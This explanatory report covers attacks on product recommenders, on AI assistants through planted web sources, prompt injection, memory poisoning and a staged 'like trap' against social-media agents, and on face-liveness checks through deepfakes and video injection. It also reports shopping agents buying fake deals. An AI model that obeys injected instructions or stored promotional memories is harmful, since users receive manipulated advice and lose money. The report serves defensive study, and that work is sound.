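On clothing with the smaller model, altering only the histories gave 26.7 percent, and adding separate changes to pictures and text raised this to 56.2 percent. Coordinating the changes raised it to 71.7 percent and hardly reduced the quality of other recommendations.

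However, the 95.4 percent for toys came from an old attack that inserts the item at random points in users' histories. This suggests that the model or the test setup accounts for some of the high figures. The paper's equations also alter the numbers extracted from a picture, so an attacker who can only upload files would have to find a picture that produces the altered numbers even after the site compresses it.

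### Where copywriting ends

Sellers have always worded descriptions to attract buyers, so a change in wording that raises an item's rank is not necessarily an attack. Three possible tests of whether an edit is an attack are whether the text is false, whether a buyer would notice something odd, and whether the edit influences only the model, not buyers. The table applies these tests to edits like those in the experiments and to an invented false claim. Few of these papers had people judge the edits, so the answers are estimates.

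| Edit | False? | Odd to a buyer? | Works only on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "long-wearing" to an eyebrow pencil's title | Only if the pencil isn't | No | No |
| Calling a film "exhilarating" | No, it is an opinion | No | No |
| Praising an unrelated film in a film's description | Not necessarily | Yes | Probably |
| Putting random words on a video's cover | Not necessarily | Yes | Probably |
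| Making tiny calculated changes to a picture | No | No | Yes |
| Calling a pencil waterproof when it isn't | Yes | Not until it rains | No |

Checking whether an edit looks odd is the least useful test, because it catches only clumsy edits. Checking whether an edit is false catches the waterproof claim, which misleads both the system and the buyer, but misses the altered picture. The third test, whether an edit raises an item's rank without making the item more appealing, comes closest to the definition of manipulation used here, because such an edit defeats the operator's purpose. The test for falsity is still needed because false claims can also persuade buyers, and the third test would miss those.

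PUDA changed the product title "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" to "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". The new title is clearer, and would be ordinary copywriting if the pencil is long-wearing. But PUDA checks only that the new title resembles the old one, not whether it is true.

A shop could apply the third test by showing the original and edited versions in the same position to different customers. If the edit raises the item's rank but not its sales, it probably affects only the model. New items have few customers, though, so the test would be slow when the shop most needs the result.

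### What the defences recover

Cleaning up the text did little against VenomRec. On clothing, standardising the text lowered the hit ratio from 71.7 to 71.0 percent, and deleting rare words lowered it to 68.2 percent. A filter for suspicious user histories had no effect. Checking whether text and pictures match should catch a careless seller, but VenomRec keeps its changes to the two consistent to pass such a check.

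A site could also rewrite descriptions before ranking. The closest test is in *Poison-RAG*, which used generated text to fill in missing descriptions and tags before the attack. Nazary and colleagues call this a partial defence because films of middling popularity resisted the attack well. For popular films, it made the attack far more damaging: the hit ratio fell by half, compared with 6 percent without the added text. This doesn't rule out rewriting a description after the seller has altered it, which could remove planted phrases but might also repeat false claims in better prose.

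Wang and colleagues measured both the protection that defenses gave and their drawbacks. Their undefended model used each video's frames as well as its cover and title. In the table, ranking quality is for established videos, and the last column shows how many of the relevant new videos reached users' top 100.

| Defence | Rise in rank from the attack, in percent of the catalogue | Change in ranking quality | Relevant new videos found |
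|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | | 11.3% |
| Training on altered picture features | 2.4 | −36% | 14.9% |
| Training on altered picture and text features | 16.5 | −13% | 14.2% |
| Training on realistic edits | 16.4 | −14% | 11.4% |
| Ranking new videos mainly by their frames | 5.4 | −4% | 17.0% |

Training on altered picture features seems to protect well, but with a serious drawback. However, it gave no protection when the attacker used new keywords and fonts. The attacker gained 18.9 points, compared with 17.9 against the undefended model. Another version of training, which penalised any rise in score after an edit, made the model mark down edited videos in general. When a creator merely repeated a video's title on its cover, the video fell by 39.6 points, compared with 10.3 under the undefended model.

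The last defence in the table computes a new video's embedding from its frames, after blurring out any text in them, and limits how far the cover and title can change it:

embedding = frame embedding + γ × σ × r.

The vector r comes from the cover and title and has length at most 1. The number σ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the cover and title match the frames. Since the user's embedding has length 1, no edit can move the score by more than γ from the value that the frames alone would give. With γ at 0.02, a video whose frames score 0.40 stays between 0.38 and 0.42. The system ranks new and established videos separately and merges the two lists by relative position, so established videos keep their usual ranking.

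The defence cut the attack's gain by 81 percent and improved recommendations of new videos, because the frames were a better guide to those videos than the packaging. On a second, smaller dataset, it gave similar protection but did not improve accuracy. It would also work poorly on static slideshows, since their frames contain little information. The guarantee covers only the packaging, so a creator who replaced half of a video with footage from a popular one still gained 23.9 points. A recommender should respond to what a video shows, so preventing this would require checking where the footage came from.

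## Planted sources and instructions in AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity can search the web for products to recommend. An attacker can therefore manipulate their recommendations by publishing a web page, commenting on somebody else's page, or getting the user to click on a link, without altering an entry in a shop's catalogue.

### How an assistant arrives at a recommendation

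When a user asks for the best antivirus program, the assistant turns the question into one or more search queries. The search engine returns links, each with a snippet of text from the page. The assistant may open some of the pages, but if a site blocks automated visitors, the assistant has only the snippet, which is typically about 25 words. A language model then picks out relevant passages and writes an answer from them, usually with links to the sources.

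Deep-research agents, which write long reports, repeat this cycle many times. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied three agents whose code is public. The average number of different pages retrieved per question ranged from about six for one agent to 28 for another.

Many assistants also have a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. According to Microsoft, this memory can hold the user's preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions, such as to always cite sources.

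Attackers can exploit this process in three ways. They can plant sources, which are pages or comments written so that the assistant retrieves them and treats their claims as fact. They can use prompt injection, which places instructions in a retrieved page that the language model may follow because it receives the page and the user's request as one stream of text. Or they can use memory poisoning, which puts an instruction or false claim into the assistant's stored memory but does not change the model's training data. The table shows how a dishonest manufacturer might use each method to promote a kettle.

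| Attack | What the manufacturer writes | How the assistant treats it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted source | A false claim that the kettle won a comparison test | As evidence | As long as searches return the page |
| Prompt injection | An order, hidden in a page, to recommend the kettle | As part of the user's request | Usually one conversation |
| Memory poisoning | An order to remember the manufacturer as a trusted source | As the user's own preference | Until somebody deletes it |

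The methods can overlap, because an order hidden in a page may tell the assistant to store something in memory.

### Pages written to be believed

Marketers use the term "generative engine optimisation" for the work of getting content into AI answers. It can be honest, as when a company publishes clear, accurate specifications that an assistant can easily find.

Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) recounts a China Central Television demonstration in which an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible features and used software to generate more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Lasso put a made-up medical claim on an ordinary-looking website. The claim appeared in AI answers in up to 98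 percent of attempts, without hidden code or prompt injection.

These demonstrations don't show how often such attacks succeed in general. The 98 percent figure is a best result, and an invented wristband is easy to promote because no genuine page contradicts the fake ones.

Zhang and colleagues studied an easier method, in which the attacker adds a comment to a page that assistants already retrieve. This avoids the hard work of getting a new page to the top of the search results. They asked the three agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17 and 23 percent of the retrieved pages came from sites where users write or upload content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same pages often came up for differently worded questions, and one product-comparison video appeared in the results for 11 questions.

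The researchers simulated the attack to avoid putting false information on the live web. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-written page that came up most often. Whenever the agent retrieved this page, their software added about 13 words to the snippet to promote an invented product or business. In one case, one added sentence led an agent to recommend Sol Azteca, a fictitious Mexican restaurant near Austin, and to cite Reddit as the source.

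| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the altered snippet | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invented product, if the agent received the snippet | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the invented product, all questions | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the other two (for Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307). The paper's abstract includes only the higher range, 38 to 51 percent, with no note that this range excludes reports where the agent never received the altered text.

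When the agent had received the altered text, between 45 and 100 percent of reports on alternatives to the AAA, a US motoring club, named the invented service. The range was zero to 30 percent for cryptocurrency investments, perhaps because the model was less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency. No agent received the altered text when researching weight-loss supplements, since few user-written pages came up repeatedly for that topic.

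Reading whole pages gave the agents a little protection. When they read entire Reddit threads with about 130 words of planted text added at the end, that text made up less than 4 percent of what they retrieved, but 18 to 31 percent of all reports still named the invented product.

The experiment favoured the attacker in some respects. The researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider might not have, and wrote the planted text knowing most of the test questions. On a real site, a moderator might delete the comment before a search engine indexed it. However, the researchers made the attack harder by putting the text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, so a newer model might behave differently.

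It is also unclear how well the results apply to commercial products. Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on these products without publishing false information, so they measured how often the products cited user-written pages. Such pages made up 12.1 percent of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent in OpenAI Deep Research, which suggests that the two differ greatly in their exposure to the attack.

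There is some evidence of real attacks. After a draft of the paper became public, a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised it was a target and changed its moderation. The researchers then asked one agent 460 questions about supplements and found that planted text made it recommend a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports. According to Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit*, Reddit responded that it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns, and that it may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to confirm that a person is behind them. That check would not stop a person paid to post one sentence.

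### Instructions that stay in memory

In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of memory poisoning by companies that want AI assistants to recommend them. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional instructions. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

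The prompts were typically behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. The user got a useful summary, so they had little reason to look further. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of advertising for the assistant to remember.

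Microsoft says an attacker can also get the instruction into the assistant's memory by hiding it in a document, email or web page that the assistant reads, or by persuading the user to paste in a prompt that contains it.

A planted instruction could take effect weeks later, in a conversation about something else. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance director clicks a summary button on a cloud provider's blog, forgets about it, and later asks an assistant to compare cloud providers. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a website might extend that trust to the comments under its articles, which anyone can write.

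The study counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count covers only email, so it probably misses many buttons on websites. The study is good evidence that ordinary companies are trying memory poisoning, but not that they have changed many recommendations.

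### Risky shops in shopping answers

In September 2026, Podqi tested how often assistants direct shoppers to suspicious websites. The firm sells brands protection against counterfeits, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi asked three assistants the same questions about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. Risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's.

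Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, apparently sold counterfeits or had an abandoned web address, and it included mentions where the assistant warned against the site. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that, of the answers with a risky site, 57 percent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned the user. About 9 percent of all answers included a risky site, so roughly one answer in twenty recommended one.

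An assistant can give a risky answer without being attacked. It can repeat a web address that the brand has given up, which becomes dangerous if a fraudster buys it. Some answers named regional shops for brands that have none. Assistants gave risky addresses 16 percent of the time when asked about regional sites or international delivery. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were genuine.

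The overall rate fell from 12 to 7 percent between two rounds of testing in the same month, so these figures may soon be out of date. Podqi also wrote the questions, and the test doesn't show how many real shoppers visited the sites or lost money. OpenAI and Google said they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests but accepted that no service is perfectly accurate.

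Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a narrower test, in which four assistants were asked about the login pages of large banks and retail brands. Malicious links appeared in 1.7 percent of the 2,905 responses. That rate is lower than Podqi's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Podqi defined risk more broadly and asked about smaller brands, for which risky links were about twice as common.

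Fraudsters seem to be adapting to AI shopping. After Russell & Bromley stopped being an independent retailer, scammers built copies of its website, which appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Android Authority's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products* reports that researchers suspect deliberate poisoning. But an assistant might also find a convincing copy through an ordinary search, especially once the real shop has gone.

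### When the user is an AI agent

A warning in an answer helps only if a person reads it before buying. Some people now let AI agents act for them, and an agent can be tricked without anyone noticing. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, describes a test in which nine models did Christmas shopping 6,156 times. The models bought an obviously fake deal 37 percent of the time, and Claude Opus was the only one that never did.

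Agents can also manage social media accounts, where a recommendation system decides what they read. An attacker who wants to influence such an agent first has to get posts into its feed. In September 2026, Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, showed how the agent's own likes can be used for this. They studied a feed that scores each post as

score = s × (1 + a),

where s is the similarity between the post and the user's profile, and a is the post's average similarity to the posts the user recently liked. A post with s = 0.80 and a = 0.50 scores 1.20. One that fits the profile less well, with s = 0.70, but closely resembles recent likes, with a = 0.90, scores 1.33 and ranks higher.

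The attacker publishes a chain of posts in five stages. The first-stage posts closely match the user's profile, so the feed shows them and the agent likes some of them. These likes raise the scores of the second-stage posts, which resemble the first but fit the profile slightly less well. Likes for the second stage then raise the scores of the third, and so on.

Xing and colleagues calculate how far from the profile the chain can go. Suppose that ordinary posts need a similarity of σ = 0.80 to get into the feed, and that the agent's recent likes are all planted posts from the last stage, with similarity x to the profile. These posts are nearly identical to each other, so another one has a ≈ 1 and scores 2x. An ordinary post at the cutoff has a similarity of about σx to the planted ones, if ordinary posts are scattered evenly around the profile, and scores σ(1 + σx). The planted post holds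 its place if

2x ≥ σ(1 + σx), or x ≥ σ / (2 − σ²).

With σ = 0.80, this gives 0.80 / 1.36, or about 0.59. Both posts then score about 1.18. Without likes, a post at 0.59 would rank below one at 0.80.

The bound would rise to 0.80 / (1.90 − 0.64), or about 0.63, if the planted posts had a similarity of only 0.90 to each other. A larger network would probably have more ordinary posts close to the user's interests, which would raise the cutoff σ. At σ = 0.90, the bound is about 0.76.

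The attacker needs several stages for the same reason. In the paper's example, the posts in successive stages have similarities of about 0.87, 0.82, 0.78, 0.73 and 0.68 to the profile. For likes on posts at 0.87 to bring in posts at 0.82, the two groups need a similarity to each other of about 0.65. Jumping straight from 0.87 to 0.68 would require a similarity of 0.995, which is impossible because two posts at those levels can't have a similarity to each other above about 0.95.

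The experiments used 50 user profiles on a simulated social network with 2,000 ordinary posts. For each profile, the attacker planted 200 posts at once, 40 for each stage. In each of 400 rounds, the system took the 100 highest-scoring posts and showed the agent ten of them at random. It calculated *a* from the agent's last five likes. The table gives averages per profile for the six models. The third column gives the number of planted posts that became candidates for the feed although their similarity to the profile alone would not have put them in the top 100.

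| Model acting as the user | Round when last-stage posts first filled half the feed | Planted posts that got in through likes | Of these, posts the agent liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 234 | 52.7 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 68.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 209 | 48.9 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 pro | 188 | 47.7 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 247 | 54.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 179 | 57.3 | 44.2 |

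The trap worked on GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek even though they liked planted posts only about as often as ordinary ones. Planted posts also took up a large share of the feed when the researchers used OpenClaw, a real personal-assistant program, with another DeepSeek model.

The chain mattered less in practice than in theory. With only last-stage posts planted, 40 of the 50 users still saw some. The planted posts were rewritten versions of ordinary posts, so likes for similar ordinary posts already raised the planted posts' scores.

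Several features of the simulation made the attack easier. The attacker knew the user's profile description, the planted posts made up about 9 percent of all posts, and the researchers removed the effects of a post's age and popularity. Many real feeds, including X's, rank posts differently. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that other ranking methods have different weaknesses. The main experiment measured what the agents saw and liked, but not whether the posts led them to do anything harmful.

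### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence against prompt injection is to separate instructions from content. The software marks text from web pages, emails and documents as material to read, so that the model follows instructions only from the user. Microsoft lists this among the protections in its Copilot assistant. This separation doesn't stop planted sources, which contain claims rather than instructions. It may also fail against the summary buttons, because they put the attacker's words in the box where the user normally types.

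Prompt filters check for known attack patterns, such as a request to summarise a page combined with an order to remember its publisher. They can catch the summary buttons, but attackers can reword their prompts, and users have good reasons to ask an assistant to remember things. Planted comments are even harder to filter. The sentence about Sol Azteca reads like any diner's recommendation, so a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove genuine advice.

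Filters for unnatural text don't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues tried three, and all of them rated the planted text as more fluent than genuine comments, so a filter set to remove clumsy writing would mostly remove genuine comments. Even when used to flag the more fluent text, the best of the three could pick the planted snippet out of a pair only about two thirds of the time. A language model could check pages instead, which would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls if it checked only user-written pages and 33 to 61 percent if it checked every page. The researchers calculated these increases but did not measure how many planted comments such a check would catch.

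Users who can see and delete stored memories can undo an attack that the other defences missed. But they have to look, and they have to recognise that they didn't ask for an entry naming a website as a trusted source. Microsoft points out that many people wouldn't know how to check. Deleting the entry also doesn't reverse a purchase it influenced.

An operator could block all user-written sites. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, but another language model's rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, and argue that such ratings mainly reflect the quality of the writing and don't capture the loss of first-hand experience. This is plausible, but their figures are weak evidence for it. Blocking also leaves the assistant open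 to false claims on ordinary websites, such as Lasso's.

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) is a set of tests for defences against misleading planted pages. Existing safeguards were largely ineffective, but a simple new one substantially reduced the success of misinformation and hardly affected how useful the answers were.

Owners' instructions also affect how well social media agents resist planted posts. Xing and colleagues gave some agents a record of their recent likes and told them to prefer novelty. Far fewer planted posts then got in through likes, and the last stages took longer to appear. Telling agents to favour posts like those they had already liked had the opposite effect. An owner who wants the agent to follow a narrow interest can't easily use this defence, because the agent would also pass over genuine posts on that subject.

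## False faces shown to the camera and false video sent in its place

People who attack recommendation systems usually have to influence data that builds up over days or weeks, but an impostor can get past a face check in seconds. The impostor either shows the camera a false face (a presentation attack) or replaces the camera's images with false ones (video injection).

The difference matters because most liveness checks look for physical traces of the object in front of the camera, such as the grain of paper, the pixel grid of a screen or the edges of a mask. Injected video doesn't need to contain any of these. Suppose a fraudster has a clear recording of the victim from a video call and sends it straight to the software. Every frame shows a living person, so a check that searches for paper or plastic finds neither. Xu, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon warn in *Principles of Designing Robust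 Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) that such a recording can easily pass.

### Deepfakes can arrive by either route

A deepfake is an image or video in which AI software has given somebody another person's face or invented a face. The term describes a type of content, though people often use it for a type of attack on face checks. An impostor can show a deepfake to the camera or send it in place of the camera's video.

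| What the video contains | Shown to the camera | Sent in place of the camera's images |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine recording of the victim | Presentation attack: a tablet plays the recording | Video injection: the software receives the recording itself |
| A deepfake of the victim | Presentation attack: a tablet plays the deepfake | Video injection: the software receives the deepfake itself |

A liveness check that recognises screens can stop a deepfake played on a tablet without being able to tell a real face from a synthetic one, because the tablet leaves the same traces whatever video it shows. A deepfake detector does not help against an injected recording of the real victim. *The Living Dead* (Wang, Luo and Lau, 2023) examines 18 software kits that developers use to add face checks to Android apps, focusing on attacks that need no deepfakes.

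Unlike a recording, a live deepfake can respond to an unexpected request to look left. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* describes fraudsters who change their apparent race, facial hair and voice during live video calls with very little effort, and reports that scammers are fooling verification systems as well as people.

The industry has started to separate these ideas. In September 2026, the identity-checking company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a classification of selfie fraud. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) describes it as an attempt to give the industry a common language.

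### What a liveness check measures

The cheapest false face is a printed photo of the victim. A video replayed on a screen adds movement, such as blinking. Masks add depth and range from cheap ones to expensive copies built from a three-dimensional model of the victim's head.

Even simple masks can fool facial recognition. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes how local government employees in Wenzhou, China, wore printed masks of their colleagues' faces to clock in for absent staff. Surveillance cameras filmed them. The entry is a machine-written summary, so some details may be unreliable. The case is also limited evidence about whether such masks would fool a bank's system, because an office attendance machine may have a weak liveness check or none.

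Texture is the easiest property to check, since it takes only an ordinary photograph. A print reproduces skin as dots of ink and loses fine detail. When a camera photographs a screen, the grids of camera sensors and screen pixels can interfere and produce wavy bands. A neural network learns to recognise these traces from examples of real and false faces. But a sharper screen or a better printer may leave traces that were not in the examples, and Xu and colleagues found that leading models failed on unfamiliar types of attack.

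Depth distinguishes a face from anything flat. Some phones measure depth by projecting infrared dots and detecting how the face distorts the pattern. An ordinary camera can estimate it from movement. Suppose the tip of a user's nose is 40 centimetres from the phone and the ears are 52 centimetres away. If the user brings the phone 20 centimetres closer, the nose looks 40/20 = 2 times as large, but the ears look only 52/32, or about 1.6, times as large. In a flat photograph, every part grows by the same factor. A mask on somebody's head has depth, so it passes this test.

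Reflected light helps identify what a surface is made of. Skin scatters some of the light beneath its surface before reflecting it, while paper and silicone reflect light differently. Most screens emit almost no infrared light, so a tablet that shows a bright face to an ordinary camera looks dark to an infrared one. Some systems flash a series of colours on the phone's screen and check whether the user's face reflects them.

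A check can also prompt the user to blink, smile or turn their head. This defeats a printed photo, but not an impostor who wears a flexible mask and follows the instructions.

Xu and colleagues observe that most research still concerns passive checks, which analyze a single image for anomalies and require no action from the user. These checks do not verify that anybody is present. The researchers consider them suitable only for low-value transactions on a secure device. For higher-value transactions, they recommend actively using the phone's sensors to change what the camera should see, then checking that the image changes as expected.

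### The two error rates

The international standard for testing liveness checks, ISO/IEC 30107, uses two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check accepts as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. Neither rate measures whether the person is who they claim to be. The liveness check should accept an impostor who shows the camera their own face, and the face matching should then reject them.

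As with the match threshold, a stricter setting reduces one error and increases the other. Suppose 10,000 genuine customers and 20 attackers use a bank's face check in one day. With a BPCER of 1 percent and an APCER of 10 percent, the check rejects 100 customers and accepts two attackers. A stricter setting might have a BPCER of 3 percent and an APCER of 5 percent. The bank would then stop one more attacker but reject another 200 customers.

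Under the standard, testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of false face. If a product stops 99 out of 100 prints and 60 out of 100 silicone masks, its APCER is 1 percent for prints and 40 percent for masks. The average of 20.5 percent would be misleading, because an attacker who knew about the weakness would use a mask.

A product can get a perfect score and still let some attacks through. If a laboratory tries a mask 150 times and the product stops it every time, the measured APCER is zero. But a product that lets through 2 percent of such attacks would get the same result about 5 percent of the time (0.98^150 = 0.048). The result also covers only the masks the laboratory tested.

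### Independent tests

NIST published its first comparison of liveness software in 2023. It tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers, all of which worked on ordinary images without special sensors, against nine types of presentation attack. Some of the attacks were meant to hide a person's identity rather than impersonate someone else. Results varied widely between products. Some developers' software could catch two or three types of attack, but none caught all nine. Combining four of the best algorithms protected against impersonation better than any of them alone.

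Those algorithms are now more than three years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a bank can buy today. The variation between products is probably the more lasting finding, and it means a good result for one product is no evidence about another.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests remote identity checks in a programme called RIVR. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that the department is extending the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. The results will depend on how the testers deliver the deepfakes. Playing them on a screen tests whether a product recognises screens, while injecting them into the video feed tests whether it recognises synthetic faces or a false video source.

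Laboratory tests in general may also overstate how well defences work in real use. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences on smartphones, identifies demographic bias, differences between datasets and controlled laboratory conditions as limits of current evaluations. It calls for standard tests under everyday conditions and for defences that can handle unfamiliar and AI-generated fakes.

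ISO/IEC 30107 covers only presentation attacks, which take place at the capture device, so a certificate under this standard is no evidence that a product protects against injected video. In 2024, the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for injection tests, which ranks below a full European standard. It distinguishes the method of getting false images into a system from the images themselves, so a laboratory can test a product on both. ISO also began work on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456.

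### How false video replaces the camera's

When a bank checks a user's face remotely, images travel from the camera through the phone's operating system to an app, and then over the internet to the bank's server. The bank controls the server, but the phone belongs to the user, who may be the attacker. Xu and colleagues explain that the operating system and the app can't verify whether a video source is a real camera. An attacker who controls the device can set up a virtual camera, a program that supplies images as a camera would. A more skilled attacker can alter the app itself. Encrypting the connection to the bank doesn't prevent either attack, because the false images enter before encryption begins.

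Xu and colleagues rate presentation attacks and deepfakes as highly likely, injected recordings as moderately likely, and injected adversarial examples as unlikely. They based these ratings on their judgement of how hard each attack is, not on counts of real attacks.

In August 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found an Android toolkit that makes fake photographs and videos appear as a live camera feed during identity checks (Okunytė, 2026, *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks*). The discovery is good evidence that such software exists ready-made, so attackers no longer have to write it themselves, but it doesn't show how often the toolkit gets past a well-defended check.

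*MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a December 2025 demonstration by iProov, a company that sells face checks. Its staff combined face-swapping software with a virtual camera, got past liveness checks in a test environment and completed an identity check under a false name. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, added the test to ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to SecurityBrief US, the case study found that deepfake software can now reproduce the facial movements that users must make in prompted checks, and that a virtual camera removes some protections that depend on trusting the phone's hardware.

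iProov's chief scientist also spoke of "an explosion in attack vectors" over the previous year. That is a vendor's description and not a measurement. Even an exact growth figure would need context. If a company detected 100 attacks in one million checks last year and 400 in four million this year, it could truthfully advertise a rise of 300 percent, although the rate of attack had not changed. A better detector would also raise the count, because it would find attacks that the old one had missed.

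### The Shanghai tax invoices

The best-known real case of video injection is a fraud against a Chinese government tax platform. *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, in the South China Morning Post, relays Shanghai prosecutors' account from a Chinese state newspaper. Two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, had run the scheme since 2018. The group bought personal information and high-definition photographs on an online black market, and used an app to turn the photographs into videos of people nodding, shaking their heads, blinking and opening their mouths.

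They then used a specially prepared phone whose camera never started during the face check, so the platform received the finished video instead. Passing the check under other people's identities let them issue fake tax invoices through a shell company they had registered.

The prosecutors valued the invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. Later accounts treated this value as a loss. MITRE (2023) wrote of "losses of over $77 million", and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, stated that the pair had fraudulently collected that amount. But someone who sells a false invoice receives a fee, not its face value. A fraudster who charges 2 percent for a false invoice with a face value of 100,000 yuan earns 2,000 yuan, and the state loses whatever tax the buyer avoids. The pair's income and the lost tax were therefore probably well below the reported figure.

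The databases are also imprecise about the type of attack. MITRE called it an adversarial attack, and AVID filed it under adversarial examples. But according to prosecutors, the fraudsters needed only a moving picture of the right face and a way to bypass the camera, and nobody calculated changes to the image to make the model fail.

### The Spanish certificates

In August 2026, Spanish police announced an arrest in a more elaborate case. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) places the arrest in Murcia, in the south-east. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), the police accuse the man of trying 38 times to impersonate 30 people. He wanted digital certificates, which let their holders make legally recognised electronic signatures. With a certificate in a victim's name, he could have signed contracts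 as that person.

The company that issued the certificates required a video call, in which an employee compared the applicant's face with the photograph on an identity card. Antipov (2026), in *Дипфейк дал сбой на секунду — и раскрыл мошенника, укравшего 30 личностей*, gives the fullest account of the suspect's method. Software altered his face in real time to match the photograph. He also held forged cards with altered photographs up to the camera and used coloured lights to imitate the security features of real cards.

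The call thus involved both kinds of deception. The face on the screen was a deepfake that replaced the camera's own picture, while the forged card was a real object in front of the lens. A deepfake detector might have flagged the face, but it would not have been designed to catch a forged physical card.

During one call the software lagged, the false face vanished for about a second, and the employees saw the man's real face. The police then traced more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, many registered in stolen names. The police did not disclose how many of the 38 applications had succeeded, so a success rate can't be calculated from this case. Employees did the checking, and an automated system might have done better or worse.

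If each of the 38 attempts had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^38, or about 86 percent. A low error rate therefore gives limited protection unless the company also recognises that the same person keeps coming back under new names. The suspect hid his internet connection and used many phones, which would have made the repeat attempts harder to link.

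### Proving that the images came from the camera

Device attestation gives the server evidence that a phone's operating system and app are in their original condition. A protected chip in the phone signs a statement to that effect with a secret key it holds, and the server verifies the signature before it accepts any images. This can expose an altered app or a modified phone, such as the one in the Shanghai case. Attestation works only on devices with a suitable chip, and an attacker may find a flaw that lets them change the phone's behaviour without changing the statement. Strict attestation also shuts out honest customers who have old or modified phones.

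Signed capture applies the same idea to the images. The camera, or a protected part of the phone close to it, signs each image as soon as it is captured, so any later substitution makes the signature invalid. The signature should also cover a fresh random number from the server. Otherwise, an attacker could save a signed video and send it again later.

An unpredictable challenge tests whether the images are a live response. If a check requires three different movements out of four, in random order, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible sequences. A video prepared for one of them has a 1 in 24 chance of passing, or about 12 percent over three independent attempts. But the Shanghai group had faces that nodded, shook, blinked and opened their mouths. With each movement as a separate clip, an attacker could play them in whatever order the system required, provided the joins didn't show.

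A live deepfake works without knowledge of the sequence, but it has to redraw the face quickly enough, and the Spanish software shows how it can fail. Checks can make this harder by requiring fast movements, or by flashing colours whose reflections the software must imitate at once. This protection will probably weaken as deepfake software gets faster, but the value of a signature doesn't depend on how realistic the false video is.

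These measures are meant to force the attacker to appear in front of the camera, where the liveness check has something physical to measure. They cannot distinguish a face from a mask, so even a phone with perfect attestation will sign a picture of a silicone mask. The table shows where each defence applies.

| Where the false images enter | Main defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
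| In front of the camera | Liveness check | A false face whose traces the check doesn't recognise |
| Between the camera and the app | Signed capture; device attestation | An attack on a device that lacks the necessary hardware |
| Inside an altered app | Device attestation | A flaw that leaves the signed statement unchanged |
| Between the app and the server | Signature that covers a fresh random number | Little, if the key stays secret |

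### A reflection between the face and the camera

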